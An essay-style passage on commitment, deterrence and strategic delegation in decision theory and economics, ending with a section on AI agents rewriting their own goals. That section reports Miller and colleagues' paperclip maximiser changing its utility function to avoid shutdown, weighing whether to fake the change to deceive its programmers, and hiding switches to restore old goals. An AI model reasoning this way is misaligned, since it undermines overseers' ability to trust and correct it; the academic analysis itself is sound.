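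But in the same paper Gauthier withdrew his defence of deterrence. He now held that you should stick to a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had made no commitment. Suppose a farmer persuades his neighbour to help with the harvest by promising to help in return, and then plans to retire to Florida. Keeping his word means some work for him, but he is better off than if he had harvested alone, so he should keep it.

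Suppose two farmers share a lane, and the one nearer the road threatens to stop maintaining it if the other stops contributing. The other stops anyway. If the first farmer carries out his threat, the lane becomes impassable, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone, as he would have done without the threat. So he shouldn't carry it out, and because he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make the threat. The nuclear defender is in the same position, because retaliating leaves it with −15, whereas an attack without any threat would have left it with −10.

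Gauthier argues that when a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it was a mistake. But the defender in the illustration always knew that there was a 10% chance of an attack, and the threat was a gamble worth taking even though it failed. Gauthier's point is better put as a question about why the defender should now increase its loss by retaliating.

His test also rules out some useful promises. In one of his examples, a farmer gets 5 if he and his neighbour don't help each other. If they do, the farmer has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing, for an average of 6.4. He would like to promise his help, but by the test he should break the promise if he turns out to be unlucky. The neighbour gets 9 without a deal and only 8 on average from a promise the farmer would break in that case, so he refuses the deal.

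Gauthier's remedy was to apply the test to general policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose money on a particular occasion and still be better off than it would be without the policy. For example, a defender facing ten separate disputes expects to lose 15 in total if it always retaliates and 50 if it never does, so it can carry out one failed threat and still be well ahead. This reasoning doesn't work for what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would do more harm if carried out than the whole policy could do good. On his revised view, a firm can rationally punish price-cutters, but a nation cannot rationally threaten a retaliation that would bring utter disaster on itself. He also suspected that threats might be pointless among fully rational people, who may adopt a policy of resisting them.

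### Changing the preference itself

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh wanted to reach Gauthier's original conclusion without saying that a rational agent ever acts against its preferences. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh 1992) applies the ordinary theory to the choice of preferences as well as acts. Before any attack, the defender wants as little harm as possible. It concludes that wanting to retaliate if attacked would best serve that aim, so it adopts that preference. If an attack comes, the defender most wants to retaliate, so retaliating is rational in the ordinary sense.

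MacIntosh argues that although the defender acquired the preference as a means of preventing the attack, it now wants to retaliate for its own sake. A critic who said the defender should drop the preference once it has failed to prevent the attack would, on this view, be confusing the reason for acquiring a preference with what the preference is for. The defender also doesn't regret having changed, because it now judges that decision by a retaliator's values.

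Lewis had considered a similar proposal in a footnote. Implanting an intention seems to require implanting a desire, which the agent then satisfies by acting on the intention. He thought this made the act rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire clashed with the agent's other desires. MacIntosh avoids the clash by having the defender reorder all its preferences, so that after an attack it ranks retaliation above saving lives. This works, but the defender has to change its preferences more than Lewis supposed.

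Kavka, who refereed the paper, raised a deeper worry. If a preference is justified only by its usefulness to an earlier one, it isn't clear why satisfying any preference should matter. MacIntosh answers that having a basic preference for something already involves caring about it. He adds that people are born with some basic preferences and need no reason to keep them unless other preferences would serve them better.

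He is less convincing about how the change happens. He claims that a rational agent's preferences change directly when it sees the advantage, much as its beliefs change when it sees evidence. But evidence for a belief concerns what the belief is about, while the advantage of wanting to retaliate has nothing to do with what retaliation is like. Few people could make themselves want to drink a toxin by thinking about the million dollars. Kavka's slow re-education is more plausible for human beings. A machine that can edit its own utility function could change its preferences more easily, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro has suggested that such a machine might add a taste for revenge this way.

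MacIntosh also refines the preference, because some enemies would attack whatever the defender wanted, and retaliating against them is a waste. In his version, the defender wants to retaliate only against attackers whom its readiness to retaliate would have made less likely to attack. In the illustration, suppose the attacks that still occur 10% of the time all come from undeterrable enemies, whom the defender can recognise. It then never retaliates, and its expected value rises from −1.5 to −1. But a deterrable enemy now gains by passing as undeterrable or by becoming so.

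Much of the disagreement between Lewis and MacIntosh is about whose preferences to use to judge retaliation. Retaliation only adds to the harm as judged by the Creator's original preferences, but the Successor prefers it to any other response to an attack. Both philosophers can accept that the Creator should make the change if it has no better way to prevent the attack. In 1984, Gauthier made the more radical claim that a defender should retaliate even if its preferences have not changed.

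### Why a CDT agent would stop following CDT

Before an attack, a CDT defender would bind or rewrite itself for the same reason as the CDT agent about to be copied, and it would give up anything worth less than 3.5 to do so. It could build a machine that retaliates automatically, change its preferences, or keep its preferences and change its decision rule. If it does none of these before the enemy attacks, it won't retaliate. For this reason, Brams and Kilgour, who model deterrence as a game, think Gauthier's calculation is sensible only if a precommitment guarantees that the defender will carry out its threats.

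If the defender can rewrite its decision rule and uses CDT to choose which rule to follow from now on, CDT recommends a different rule. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls a rule self-recommending if the way its followers would behave is among those the rule ranks best. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, to change their preferences or to break the rule, since even a good rule may look bad to them. With these agents excluded, CDT is still not self-recommending. In the illustration, it values a retaliator's behaviour at −1.5 and its own followers' behaviour at −5.

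The change also has to come before the enemy makes its final judgement of the defender. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Meacham describes, the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, so even a CDT agent that can bind itself takes both boxes.

### Whether being unable to bind oneself is an excuse

A defender of CDT can argue that the agent lacks a useful ability, like someone who loses a race because he has no car, and that the theory isn't at fault. The philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne made this argument about a case they call Satan's Apple.

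Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. If she follows CDT, she therefore takes every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she would take some finite number and stay in Eden.

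Meacham rejects what he calls the Binding Principle, the claim that such results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. If Eve could bind herself, she would be in a different situation, and her success there wouldn't excuse the advice the theory gives her in this one. He compares the principle to excusing a theory's bad advice because the agent had no coin to toss. Omniscience would be useful too, but a theory still has to give good advice to people who don't know everything.

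The excuse would be a fair one if no theory could do better without binding. Meacham shows that some can by constructing one, which he calls committal decision theory. It evaluates complete plans, each saying what the agent would do in every decision it might face, using the agent's initial probabilities P₀ and initial utilities u₀:

**value of plan s = the sum over outcomes of P₀(o if I follow s) × u₀(o)**

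The agent then does whatever the best plan prescribes for its present situation. It acts as it would have bound itself to act, even if it never made a commitment or considered the matter in advance. Meacham does not reject the idea that one should do what one would have bound oneself to do, and his argument makes it more attractive, because a theory based on it avoids the disaster without needing the excuse.

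He admits that committal decision theory, the new theory, has odd results of its own. For example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best plan is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, although she will probably drink once she is there.

The nuclear defender has a version of Eve's problem. A CDT defender without an automatic weapon faces a 50% chance of attack and can blame its lack of equipment. A defender that also lacks the weapon but follows committal decision theory would retaliate if attacked, and if the enemy can tell, the chance of attack is only 10%.

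### Retaliating without wanting to

UDT gives nearly the same advice. The main difference is that UDT uses the agent's present utilities, which doesn't matter here because the defender's preferences never change. The UDT defender compares the policy of retaliating, worth −1.5, with the policy of not retaliating, worth −5, and adopts the first. If an attack comes, it retaliates even though it still prefers not retaliating (−10) to retaliating (−15).

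The policy is worthwhile only if the enemy has a good chance of predicting it. Suppose that the enemy predicts it with probability q, and otherwise attacks half the time, as before. The chance of attack is then 0.5 − 0.4q, so the policy of retaliating is worth 6q − 7.5. This is better than the −5 from not retaliating only if q is above about 42%. Below that, a UDT defender doesn't retaliate either. It might then do better to become vengeful, since spies can judge a general's temper more easily than his decision theory.

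Gauthier's objection to his own earlier view also applies here, since a defender that retaliates is persisting with a plan after learning that it has led to disaster. A UDT defender can accept this description and still retaliate. It already allowed for a 10% chance of this outcome, and a policy of retaliating except when an attack happens is the same as the policy of not retaliating, which is worth −5. A CDT defender rejects this reasoning, just as it keeps its $100 in counterfactual mugging.

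UDT doesn't remove Kavka's moral paradox. Even if the defender's utility function gives full weight to innocent lives, including those in the enemy's cities, UDT may still require the defender to kill millions of people for no further benefit. Kavka thought nobody who was both rational and good could intend this. A supporter of UDT has to say that such a person could both intend it and do it.

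## Owners who hire managers with different goals

A nation with scruples about retaliating can make its threats more believable by giving command to someone with fewer scruples. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling remarked that extortionists use thugs and sadists to collect their money, and that a government may conspicuously give authority to a commander whose motives everyone knows. If a threat fails, an employer might be unwilling to carry it out, but people expect that a sadist would. Schelling concluded that it can be rational to choose irrational partners or agents.

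Economists call this strategic delegation, and they have mostly studied it through managers' pay. John Vickers published a model of it in 1985, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) developed a similar one. A firm's owner wants profit, but she may earn more if her manager wants something else. She is the Creator, her manager is the Successor, and the manager of a rival firm is the Counterparty. Nobody in these models has to be irrational, because a sales commission is enough to give the manager a different goal.

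### How a sales bonus can raise profits

Two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce without knowing the other's decision, and the price settles at whatever level sells the total. Economists call this the Cournot model. In this illustration, the firms sell q1 and q2 units, and each unit sells for 12 − q1 − q2 more than it costs to make. Firm 1's profit is therefore

**q1 × (12 − q1 − q2)**

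Suppose the owner of firm 1 has her manager maximise profit plus a bonus of θ1 for every unit sold. He then maximises q1 × (12 + θ1 − q1 − q2), and his best quantity is

**q1 = (12 + θ1 − q2) / 2**

Whatever he expects the rival to sell, he sells θ1/2 more than he would without the bonus. Firm 2's manager follows the corresponding rule. For each extra unit he expects from firm 1, he sells half a unit less, because the extra unit lowers the price. When both managers' expectations are correct,

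**q1 = (12 + 2θ1 − θ2) / 3 and q2 = (12 + 2θ2 − θ1) / 3**

and the profit on each unit is (12 − θ1 − θ2)/3.

Without bonuses, each firm sells 4 units at a profit of 4 per unit and earns 16. If only firm 1 pays a bonus, its profit is (12 − θ1)(12 + 2θ1)/9, which is highest when θ1 is 3. Firm 1 then sells 6 units and firm 2 sells 3, both at a profit of 3 per unit, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9.

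Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 responds by selling less. If firm 1 sold 6 while firm 2 still sold 4, firm 1 would earn 12, which is 4 less than before. When firm 2 cuts its sales from 4 to 3, firm 1's profit rises by 6, for a net gain of 2.

The owner could not get this result by running the firm herself and announcing that she would sell 6. If the rival believed her and sold 3, she would do better to sell 4.5 and earn 20.25, and the rival can work this out. The manager sells 6 because his bonus makes him want to when the rival sells 3.

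In Fershtman and Judd's version, the manager maximises a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. Revenue is profit plus costs, so if the true unit cost is c, the manager acts as if it were αc. This is equivalent to maximising profit plus a bonus of (1 − α)c per unit. When unit costs are very low, the best α can be negative, meaning that the owner earns the most profit by penalising her manager for profit.

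### The owners' dilemma

The second owner can pay a bonus too. The first owner's best bonus is 3 − θ2/4, where θ2 is the second owner's bonus, and the second owner's best bonus is 3 − θ1/4. If each chooses the best bonus given the other's, each pays 2.4, sells 4.8 and earns 11.52. The table shows the owners' profits, firm 1's first, if each chooses between a bonus of 2.4 and none.

| | Firm 2 pays no bonus | Firm 2 pays 2.4 |
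|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 pays no bonus | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| Firm 1 pays 2.4 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which paying the bonus is defecting. Their customers benefit because the firms sell more at a lower price. Fershtman and Judd also show that if one firm has lower costs, the bonuses increase its share of the market, so production becomes more efficient.

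A CDT owner pays the bonus. The owners choose their contracts at the same time, so her contract cannot affect the other owner's, but it will affect what the other's manager does. An FDT or UDT owner who knew that the other owner reasoned exactly as she did would instead look for the best bonus for both to choose. In the illustration, that is −3, a penalty on sales. Each firm would then sell 3 and earn 18, as much as the two could earn by openly fixing their output together. Two such owners could also do without managers and each sell 3. None of these decision theories gives any weight to the customers unless the owners care about them.

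The incentive to distort a manager's goals depends on the number of rivals. A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so she wants her manager to maximise profit. Fershtman and Judd prove that owners in a very crowded market want the same, because a single firm's output hardly affects the others. Extending the illustration to n identical firms gives a bonus of 12(n − 1)/(n² + 1). The bonus is 2.4 with two or three firms, about 1.1 with ten and about 0.12 with a hundred.

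Owners also have to choose the bonus before they know their costs. If each firm's costs vary independently, a bonus that suits one outcome will be wrong for another. Fershtman and Judd find that owners then keep their managers closer to maximising profit. If the same shock hits both firms, such as a rise in the price of a material they both use, owners move their managers' goals further from profit.

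### Why the sign reverses when firms compete on price

Suppose instead that the two products differ slightly and each firm chooses its price. When one firm raises its price, the other can raise its own without losing as many customers as before. An owner therefore wants her rival to expect high prices from her firm, so she makes her manager *less* keen to sell. In Fershtman and Judd's model of this market, α is greater than 1, so the manager acts as if production cost more than it does.

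Suppose that production costs nothing and that the number of units each firm sells is 21 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If both managers maximise profit, each charges 14 and earns 196 for his firm. If one owner deducts 1.875 from her manager's score for each unit he sells, he raises his price to 15, and the rival responds by charging 14.25. The first firm's profit rises to about 197 and the rival's to about 203. If each owner chooses the best deduction given the other's, both firms charge about 15.3 and earn about 204.

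Under price competition, delegation therefore benefits both owners at their customers' expense instead of creating a dilemma. Sklivas, who published a similar model in 1987, also found that delegation moved firms towards perfect competition when they chose quantities and towards collusion when they chose prices. In the price case, the owner who restrains her manager gains less than the rival who merely responds, so each would rather the other went first.

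Fershtman and Judd conclude from the two cases that an owner should push her manager in whichever direction makes rivals respond in her favour. If rivals advertise less when they expect a firm to advertise heavily, its owner should encourage heavy advertising. She can do this by offering her manager a bonus for it, or by hiring someone with a reputation for loving advertisements. The bonus resembles Schelling's bet, and hiring such a manager resembles a change of preferences. Both methods affect rivals in the same way if rivals can observe them equally easily.

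### A manager who cannot be pushed

In the quantity game, the second owner can defend herself against an aggressive rival by ordering her manager to sell exactly 4, whatever the other firm does. If the first owner still pays a bonus of 3, her manager sells 5.5 and she earns 13.75, less than the 16 she would earn without a bonus. The second owner earns 10, instead of the 9 she would earn without the order. Once the first owner understands the order, she stops paying the bonus, and each firm earns 16.

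Fershtman and Judd recognised that this is a problem for their theory. If owners know the state of the market in advance and can give fixed orders, it is also an equilibrium for both to order 4, since neither owner could do better by changing her contract alone. Both prefer this equilibrium to the outcome with bonuses, so they would probably settle on it.

Their answer is that owners don't know the state of the market in advance, so they need managers. Suppose the 12 in the illustration is only an average, and the true figure is equally likely to be 6 or 18. If two owners both order 4, each loses 8 in the bad market and makes 40 in the good one, for an average of 16. If one of them instead lets her manager adjust to the market and maximise profit, he sells 1 in the bad market and 7 in the good one, and she earns 25 on average. But a manager who adjusts to the market will also adjust to his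 rival's contract, which gives the other owner a reason to pay a bonus again.

An owner who follows UDT and runs her own firm can use the same defence, provided that her rival can predict her policy. She only needs a policy of ignoring contracts designed to make her sell less, such as a bonus the rival pays its manager. She can still adjust her sales when demand falls. A manager who maximises profit can't make this distinction, because he responds to anything that lowers the price.

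### Secret contracts

So far, each manager has known how the other firm pays its manager. Suppose instead that an owner shows everyone a contract with a bonus of 3, then privately tells her manager to maximise profit. If the rival believes the contract, the owner earns 20.25. A rival who expects this trick ignores the published contract and sells 4, so the owner might as well have let her manager maximise profit openly. A secret contract can change what her own manager does but not how the rival responds, so it brings only the direct loss.

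Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that contracts others cannot observe have no value as commitments if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing someone, and that owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. When they do, owners include terms purely to motivate managers or to share risk, and those terms can commit the managers as a side effect. For example, suppose a firm selling encyclopaedias door to door has to pay its salesmen by the copy because it cannot watch them. Its rivals can predict aggressive selling without seeing a contract, because they know what kind of contract the firm needs.

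An owner can also lose the advantage of committing to a contract first if there is even a slight chance that the rival will misread it. Huck, Müller and Normann (2000), in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, mention a result by the economist Kyle Bagwell on games in which one player moves first and the other sees the move imperfectly. Suppose the rival is certain that the owner will pay a bonus of 3, and sees the contract through a slightly unreliable report. If the report shows no bonus, the rival assumes that the report is wrong and still sells 3. The owner can then drop the bonus without losing its benefit, so the rival should never have been certain that she would pay it. Bagwell's analysis implies that any noise at all removes the advantage of moving first. The argument depends on the rival being certain of the owner's choice beforehand, which real competitors rarely are.

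Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, and defend this by noting that firms seldom change them. Managers who compete for long enough will presumably learn how their rivals are motivated. Owners also want these incentives to be public, since rivals won't respond to a bonus they don't know about. But an owner who announces a false contract also wants to be believed, so this desire doesn't show that a contract is real. An owner may therefore do better to hire a natural salesman, whose temperament she can't change, than to pay an ordinary one a bonus that she can quickly amend.

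### Contracts that owners can change

Even a public contract fails as a commitment if the owner can secretly replace it after her rival has responded, and the house buyer's bet had the same weakness. Once firm 2 has committed to selling 3, the owner of firm 1 gains 2.25 by having her manager sell 4.5 instead of 6. A manager's pay is usually a small fraction of the profits, so the owner can compensate him for his lost bonus and keep most of the gain.

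Open renegotiation has nearly the opposite effect. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines a Cournot duopoly in which owners can revise their contracts, and others can see the revisions, before the contracts become common knowledge and the managers compete. The contracts keep their strategic value, and owners can use them to reach any result that gives each at least the profit from ordinary delegation. In the illustration, that includes the 18 each that they would earn by fixing output together. The threat of returning to the ordinary result, worth 11.52 each, sustains the arrangement. An owner has less reason to exploit a restrained rival if the rival can see the new contract and revise her own. Whether the rival sees the final contract in time therefore matters more than whether the owner could have changed it.

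### Almost any outcome

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, let owners choose contracts other than sales bonuses, but still assume that everyone knows the terms of each contract. They show that suitable contracts can make any Pareto optimal outcome the only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, everyone's plan would still be best for them at every stage of the game.

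Giving managers a target can make better outcomes possible. Suppose each manager receives a fixed bonus if his firm earns at least 18, and nothing extra for exceeding it. If both firms sell 3, both managers get their bonuses and neither has any reason to sell more. The two firms together can earn at most 36, so neither owner can get more than 18 as long as the other firm reaches its target.

If one owner switches to a manager who maximises profit, the other firm can reach 18 only by selling 6. The new manager's best response is to sell 3, which earns the owner who switched 9. The example is incomplete, because a manager who sees no hope of reaching his target doesn't care how much he sells, and a full scheme has to deal with that. But it shows why a restrained manager isn't necessarily easy to exploit. He holds back only if his firm gets its share, whereas an owner who simply paid her manager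 to sell less would encourage her rival to sell more.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes the result of Fershtman and colleagues as a partial folk theorem. Folk theorems mostly concern repeated games, and show that players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes if they punish anyone who deviates. Delegates can achieve something similar in a game played only once, as can programs that read each other's code.

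The result is good for the owners, but it makes what they will do hard to predict. Equal shares of 18 are Pareto optimal, but so is a division in which one firm earns 30 and the other 6. Contracts can support either division, so the owners still have to agree on one, and each would like to publish her contract first. Some of the contracts may also be illegal. Fershtman and Judd point out that rewarding a manager for his competitor's profits would look very much like collusion.

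### What managers did in the laboratory

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested the quantity model's prediction on 72 students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each student acted as the owner or the manager of a firm in a two-firm market. The owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a bonus for sales. Everyone in the market saw the contracts, and then the managers chose among four quantities. The market was the one in the illustration, but with every quantity five times as large. The predicted sales were therefore 20 per firm with two profit contracts and 24 per firm with two bonus contracts. If the contracts differed, the predicted sales were 28 for the manager with the bonus and 16 for the other.

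Each session covered 15 "years". In one version of the experiment, the same two firms met every year, and the managers chose quantities four times a year. Another version kept the four decisions but matched firms at random each year. A third matched firms at random and had managers choose only once a year. Owners made 180 contract choices in each version, and the theory predicts that they would choose the bonus nearly every time. They chose it 32 times with a fixed rival (17.8%), 29 times with random rivals and four decisions a year (16.1%), and 48 times with random rivals and one decision a year (26.7%). In the version with random rivals and four decisions, no owner chose it in the last five years.

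The owners had good reason to avoid it. When the contracts differed, managers without a bonus sold between 20.6 and 23.0 on average, rather than 16, while those with a bonus sold between 23.9 and 26.3. The 2000 working paper reports the owners' resulting earnings per decision.

| Own contract / rival's contract | Theory | Fixed rival | Random rivals, four decisions a year | Random rivals, one decision a year |
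|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit / profit | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Bonus / profit | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
| Profit / bonus | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
| Bonus / bonus | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |

In theory, an owner earns more with the bonus whichever contract her rival chooses, but owners in the experiment earned less with it in every case. The last row is weak evidence because both owners chose the bonus in only 13 of the 270 yearly markets, but the comparison in the first two rows is based on many more.

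Ordinary cooperation explains only part of this. In an earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiment that Huck and colleagues use for comparison, players cooperated about 22% of the time with changing partners and 52% with a fixed one. The owners in Berlin chose the "cooperative" profit contract at least 73% of the time. Cooperation also usually declines with repetition, but here it held steady or increased. By the later rounds, an owner who cared only about money would have made the same choice, because managers without a bonus were punishing managers with one.

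Huck and colleagues suggest that these managers disliked earning less than their rivals. The payoff tables show that they could act on that dislike and lose little. If the rival with a bonus sold 28, a manager on a profit contract got 33 points by selling 16 and 31 by selling 20. Selling 20 instead of 16 therefore lost him 2 points and cut his rival's pay from 67 to 55. Heifetz and colleagues used the same property, that payoffs change little near the best choice, to show that a Creator loses little by adopting a slight bias. For the same reason, the Counterparty loses little by refusing to give way completely, and the Creator's gain depends on the Counterparty giving way.

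The experiment is a limited test of how firms behave. The students had very few contracts and quantities to choose from, and both firms had the same costs, so falling behind a rival was easy to notice and resent. Huck and colleagues suggest the theory might do better in a market where unequal costs make some inequality unavoidable. Professional managers may also take a larger competitor's expansion less personally than the students did.

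*Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) reports that a later experiment, by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues in 2016, found somewhat more support for the theory. Owners in that experiment made their managers more aggressive by paying them less when competitors' profits rose. This contract differs from a sales bonus, so the experiment is not a strict replication.

Proposers also earned significantly more when they used a delegate in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment with the Ultimatum Game, a bargaining game, which Huck and colleagues describe. One possible reason is that responders hesitate to punish a greedy proposer when refusing the offer would also hurt the delegate, who might be blameless.

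### Natural selection as the Creator

A manufactured preference can spread without anyone choosing it. If people with a certain taste have more offspring, the taste becomes more common, even if none of them knows why it helps. Reproductive success then replaces the Creator's utility function. Economists call this way of studying preferences the indirect evolutionary approach.

Suppose that pairs of sellers from a large population meet at random in the quantity market, and that the profits in the illustration determine how many offspring each has. At first everyone cares only about profit and earns 16. If sellers can see each other's tastes, a newcomer who enjoys selling for its own sake, as if he received a bonus of 3, earns 18, so the taste spreads. Once everyone has it at a strength of 2.4, no other strength does better, and everyone earns 11.52. Natural selection thus leads to the same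 dilemma that the owners reach through contracts.

A mistaken belief can have the same effect as a preference. A seller who thinks each unit costs 3 less than it does behaves exactly like one who gets a bonus of 3 per unit, so overconfidence can raise profits. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel apply their general method to overconfidence and to preferences that depend on how others fare. The paper tracks how the whole mix of preferences changes over time and where it ends up, whereas much of the earlier work examined whether a population that already had certain preferences could resist newcomers.

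Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), seem at first to contradict the story of the eager sellers. They find that if people can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would leave them all better off if they all followed it. Selling 4.8 each is inefficient, because the sellers would each earn 18 if they each sold 3.

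The difference lies in which preferences can arise. Dekel and colleagues allow any preferences, including those of a newcomer who is indifferent between all outcomes and can therefore behave differently with different partners. Such newcomers can sell 4.8 when they meet an eager seller, earning 11.52, and 3 when they recognise one of their own, earning 18. They do better on average than the eager sellers and so replace them. A simple taste for selling doesn't allow this, because its strength is the same whoever the partner is. Richer contracts helped the owners in much the same way, by letting their managers be restrained with some rivals and firm with others.

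If nobody can see anyone's preferences, newcomers cannot recognise each other, and Dekel and colleagues find that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs counted in offspring. Each person then responds to everyone else's behaviour as if he cared only about reproducing. In the illustration, each seller goes back to selling 4. A newcomer with a hidden taste for selling, worth 3 a unit to him, would sell 5.5 against a rival who still sold 4, and would earn 13.75 instead of 16. Other preferences can survive if they lead to the same behaviour, for example if modesty leads a seller to sell 4.

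Most preferences are partly visible. Suppose rivals see the newcomer's taste with probability p, he knows whether they have seen it, and everyone else cares only about profit. The most profitable strength for his taste is then 3 if p is 1, about 1.4 if p is a half, and about 0.27 if p is a tenth. Even a taste that rivals are unlikely to see raises his profit slightly, provided it is weak. This assumes that rivals who see his taste see it correctly. If their impressions could be wrong, they would dismiss signs of a very rare taste as an error, much as the rival in Bagwell's argument dismisses an unexpected report.

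The students' willingness to punish aggressive rivals is harder to explain this way. Owners who met a different firm each year couldn't know how willing a particular manager was to punish, but they could learn what to expect from managers in general. When managers made four decisions a year, the owners eventually stopped paying bonuses, but when managers made only one, between three and five of the twelve owners still paid a bonus in each of the last five years. A manager who punished an aggressive rival lost points, while much of the benefit went to firms that would later meet the same owner. If rivals can't tell which managers are willing to punish, natural selection favours managers who leave the punishing to others.

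## An AI that rewrites its goals to bargain better

An AI that could edit its own code could change its goals directly, but the usual argument is that it wouldn't want to. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect their goals unless something counteracted that tendency. An AI that loves books would resist a change that made it want to burn them, because it would judge the change by its current goals.

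In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro lists three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the AI for every moment in which its stored utility function is zero. Or the function might take up so much memory that the AI gains by deleting the parts it never expects to use. He thought the first case obscure and the second unlikely. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an AI in a conflict could change its utility function to value retribution, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then show its opponent the new version. The reasoning is the same as the nuclear defender's, and it also fails if the opponent doesn't believe the change is real.

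An AI may also have reason to change its goals so that others will trust its promises. Without that trust, it may miss good deals, as Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, and let others verify that it has this goal. It might also change its goals to please or annoy others who care what those goals are.

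### The paperclip maximiser's concessions

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the idea through a story about an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad rather than specialised abilities. Its programmers tell it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it cares about nothing else. When it makes itself about as intelligent as a human being, they start to worry that it will one day turn them into paperclips. It considers promising to look after them, but it can see that its future self would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and that they can probably see this too. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. Later it finds that other people also have reason to fear it, and it cuts the weight on paperclips to a third to make room for humanity.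 As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is able to.

The first concession could get the AI more paperclips. Suppose, for illustration, that the programmers would leave a pure paperclip maximiser running with a probability of 10%, and an AI that shared their concerns with a probability of 90%. Left running, the first would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips and the second 500. The AI then expects 100 tonnes if it keeps its goals and 450 if it changes them. Pretending to change would bring an expected 900 tonnes if the programmers never saw through it. If they switch off any AI they catch pretending, a real change is better only when they would catch it more than half the time. The AI in the story considers pretending and decides that the risk is too high.

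After changing its goals, the AI becomes suspicious of its former self. The old paperclip maximiser would have liked to hide a switch that later restored its original goals, and to leave false memories so that the new version never suspected. The AI therefore uses a good deal of computing power to search itself for one. Other agents have the same worry, so the change impresses them less.

Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI should change its utility function when it expects the change to lead to better results, as judged by the original function. They think this will usually require that the AI cares how others treat it, and that others can at least partly observe its goals.

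They also argue that changing its goals can be part of an AI's best behaviour, even when judged by its old goals. One might object that if the behaviour new goals would produce serves the old goals better, then the AI's original behaviour wasn't the best, and it could simply switch to the better behaviour and keep its goals. In reply, they imagine a villain who will shoot the AI and destroy everything it values unless it adopts the goals he specifies. He has a scanner that reads utility functions, so acting as if it had those goals wouldn't satisfy him.

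The reply works because the villain scans for goals. If he predicted behaviour instead, an updateless AI could satisfy him without changing its goals. An updateless paperclip maximiser might spare its programmers without caring about them, just as the FDT traveller pays the driver. But the programmers would have to predict what it would do once it was far more intelligent than they were, and reading its utility function might be easier. Miller and colleagues recognise that the choice of decision theory probably matters here, especially for blackmail, but leave that question aside.

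### When honesty and compromise backfire

Being unable to lie can help an AI win people's trust, but it also stops the AI from keeping secrets. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows that it is weak destroys it, and one who can't tell raids the surrounding fields. An AI that cannot lie will announce a strong castle, so the attacker infers from silence that the castle is weak. An AI that can lie reveals nothing, because the attacker ignores whatever it says. Suppose being left alone is worth 0 to the AI, a raid −2 and losing the castle −10. The AI then averages −5 if it cannot lie and −2 if it can. It would do better being unable to lie only if losing the castle were less than twice as bad as a raid.

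An AI may come under pressure to rewrite its goals merely because others know that it can. If it could visibly make itself hate lying but doesn't, people will wonder why. Its reputation also gives it less reason to keep its promises, since it could break one and then restore people's trust by rewriting itself.

A more serious danger is that the Successor may agree to further changes that the Creator would have hated. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and adopt a shared utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks, because each expects this to produce more of its favourite product. They then meet a powerful AI that wants more thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks that peace would bring can outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they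 agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each of the two changes it accepted was an improvement by the goals it had at the time.

The AI could have protected itself by adding a clause to its new utility function against any later change that would be bad by the standard of its original goals. But the clause would have made the AI a less reassuring ally, because it might have stopped valuing thumbtacks if the alliance no longer produced enough paperclips.

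### Whether this refutes the orthogonality thesis

How much an AI would change its goals depends on its competitors. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is much more powerful than everyone else to keep its goals, because it doesn't need others to approve of them. An AI with a few strong neighbours would probably make some changes. They also describe a third, "hyper-competitive" environment, in which many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive. Any AI that falls slightly behind dies, and the AIs don't coordinate to limit the competition.

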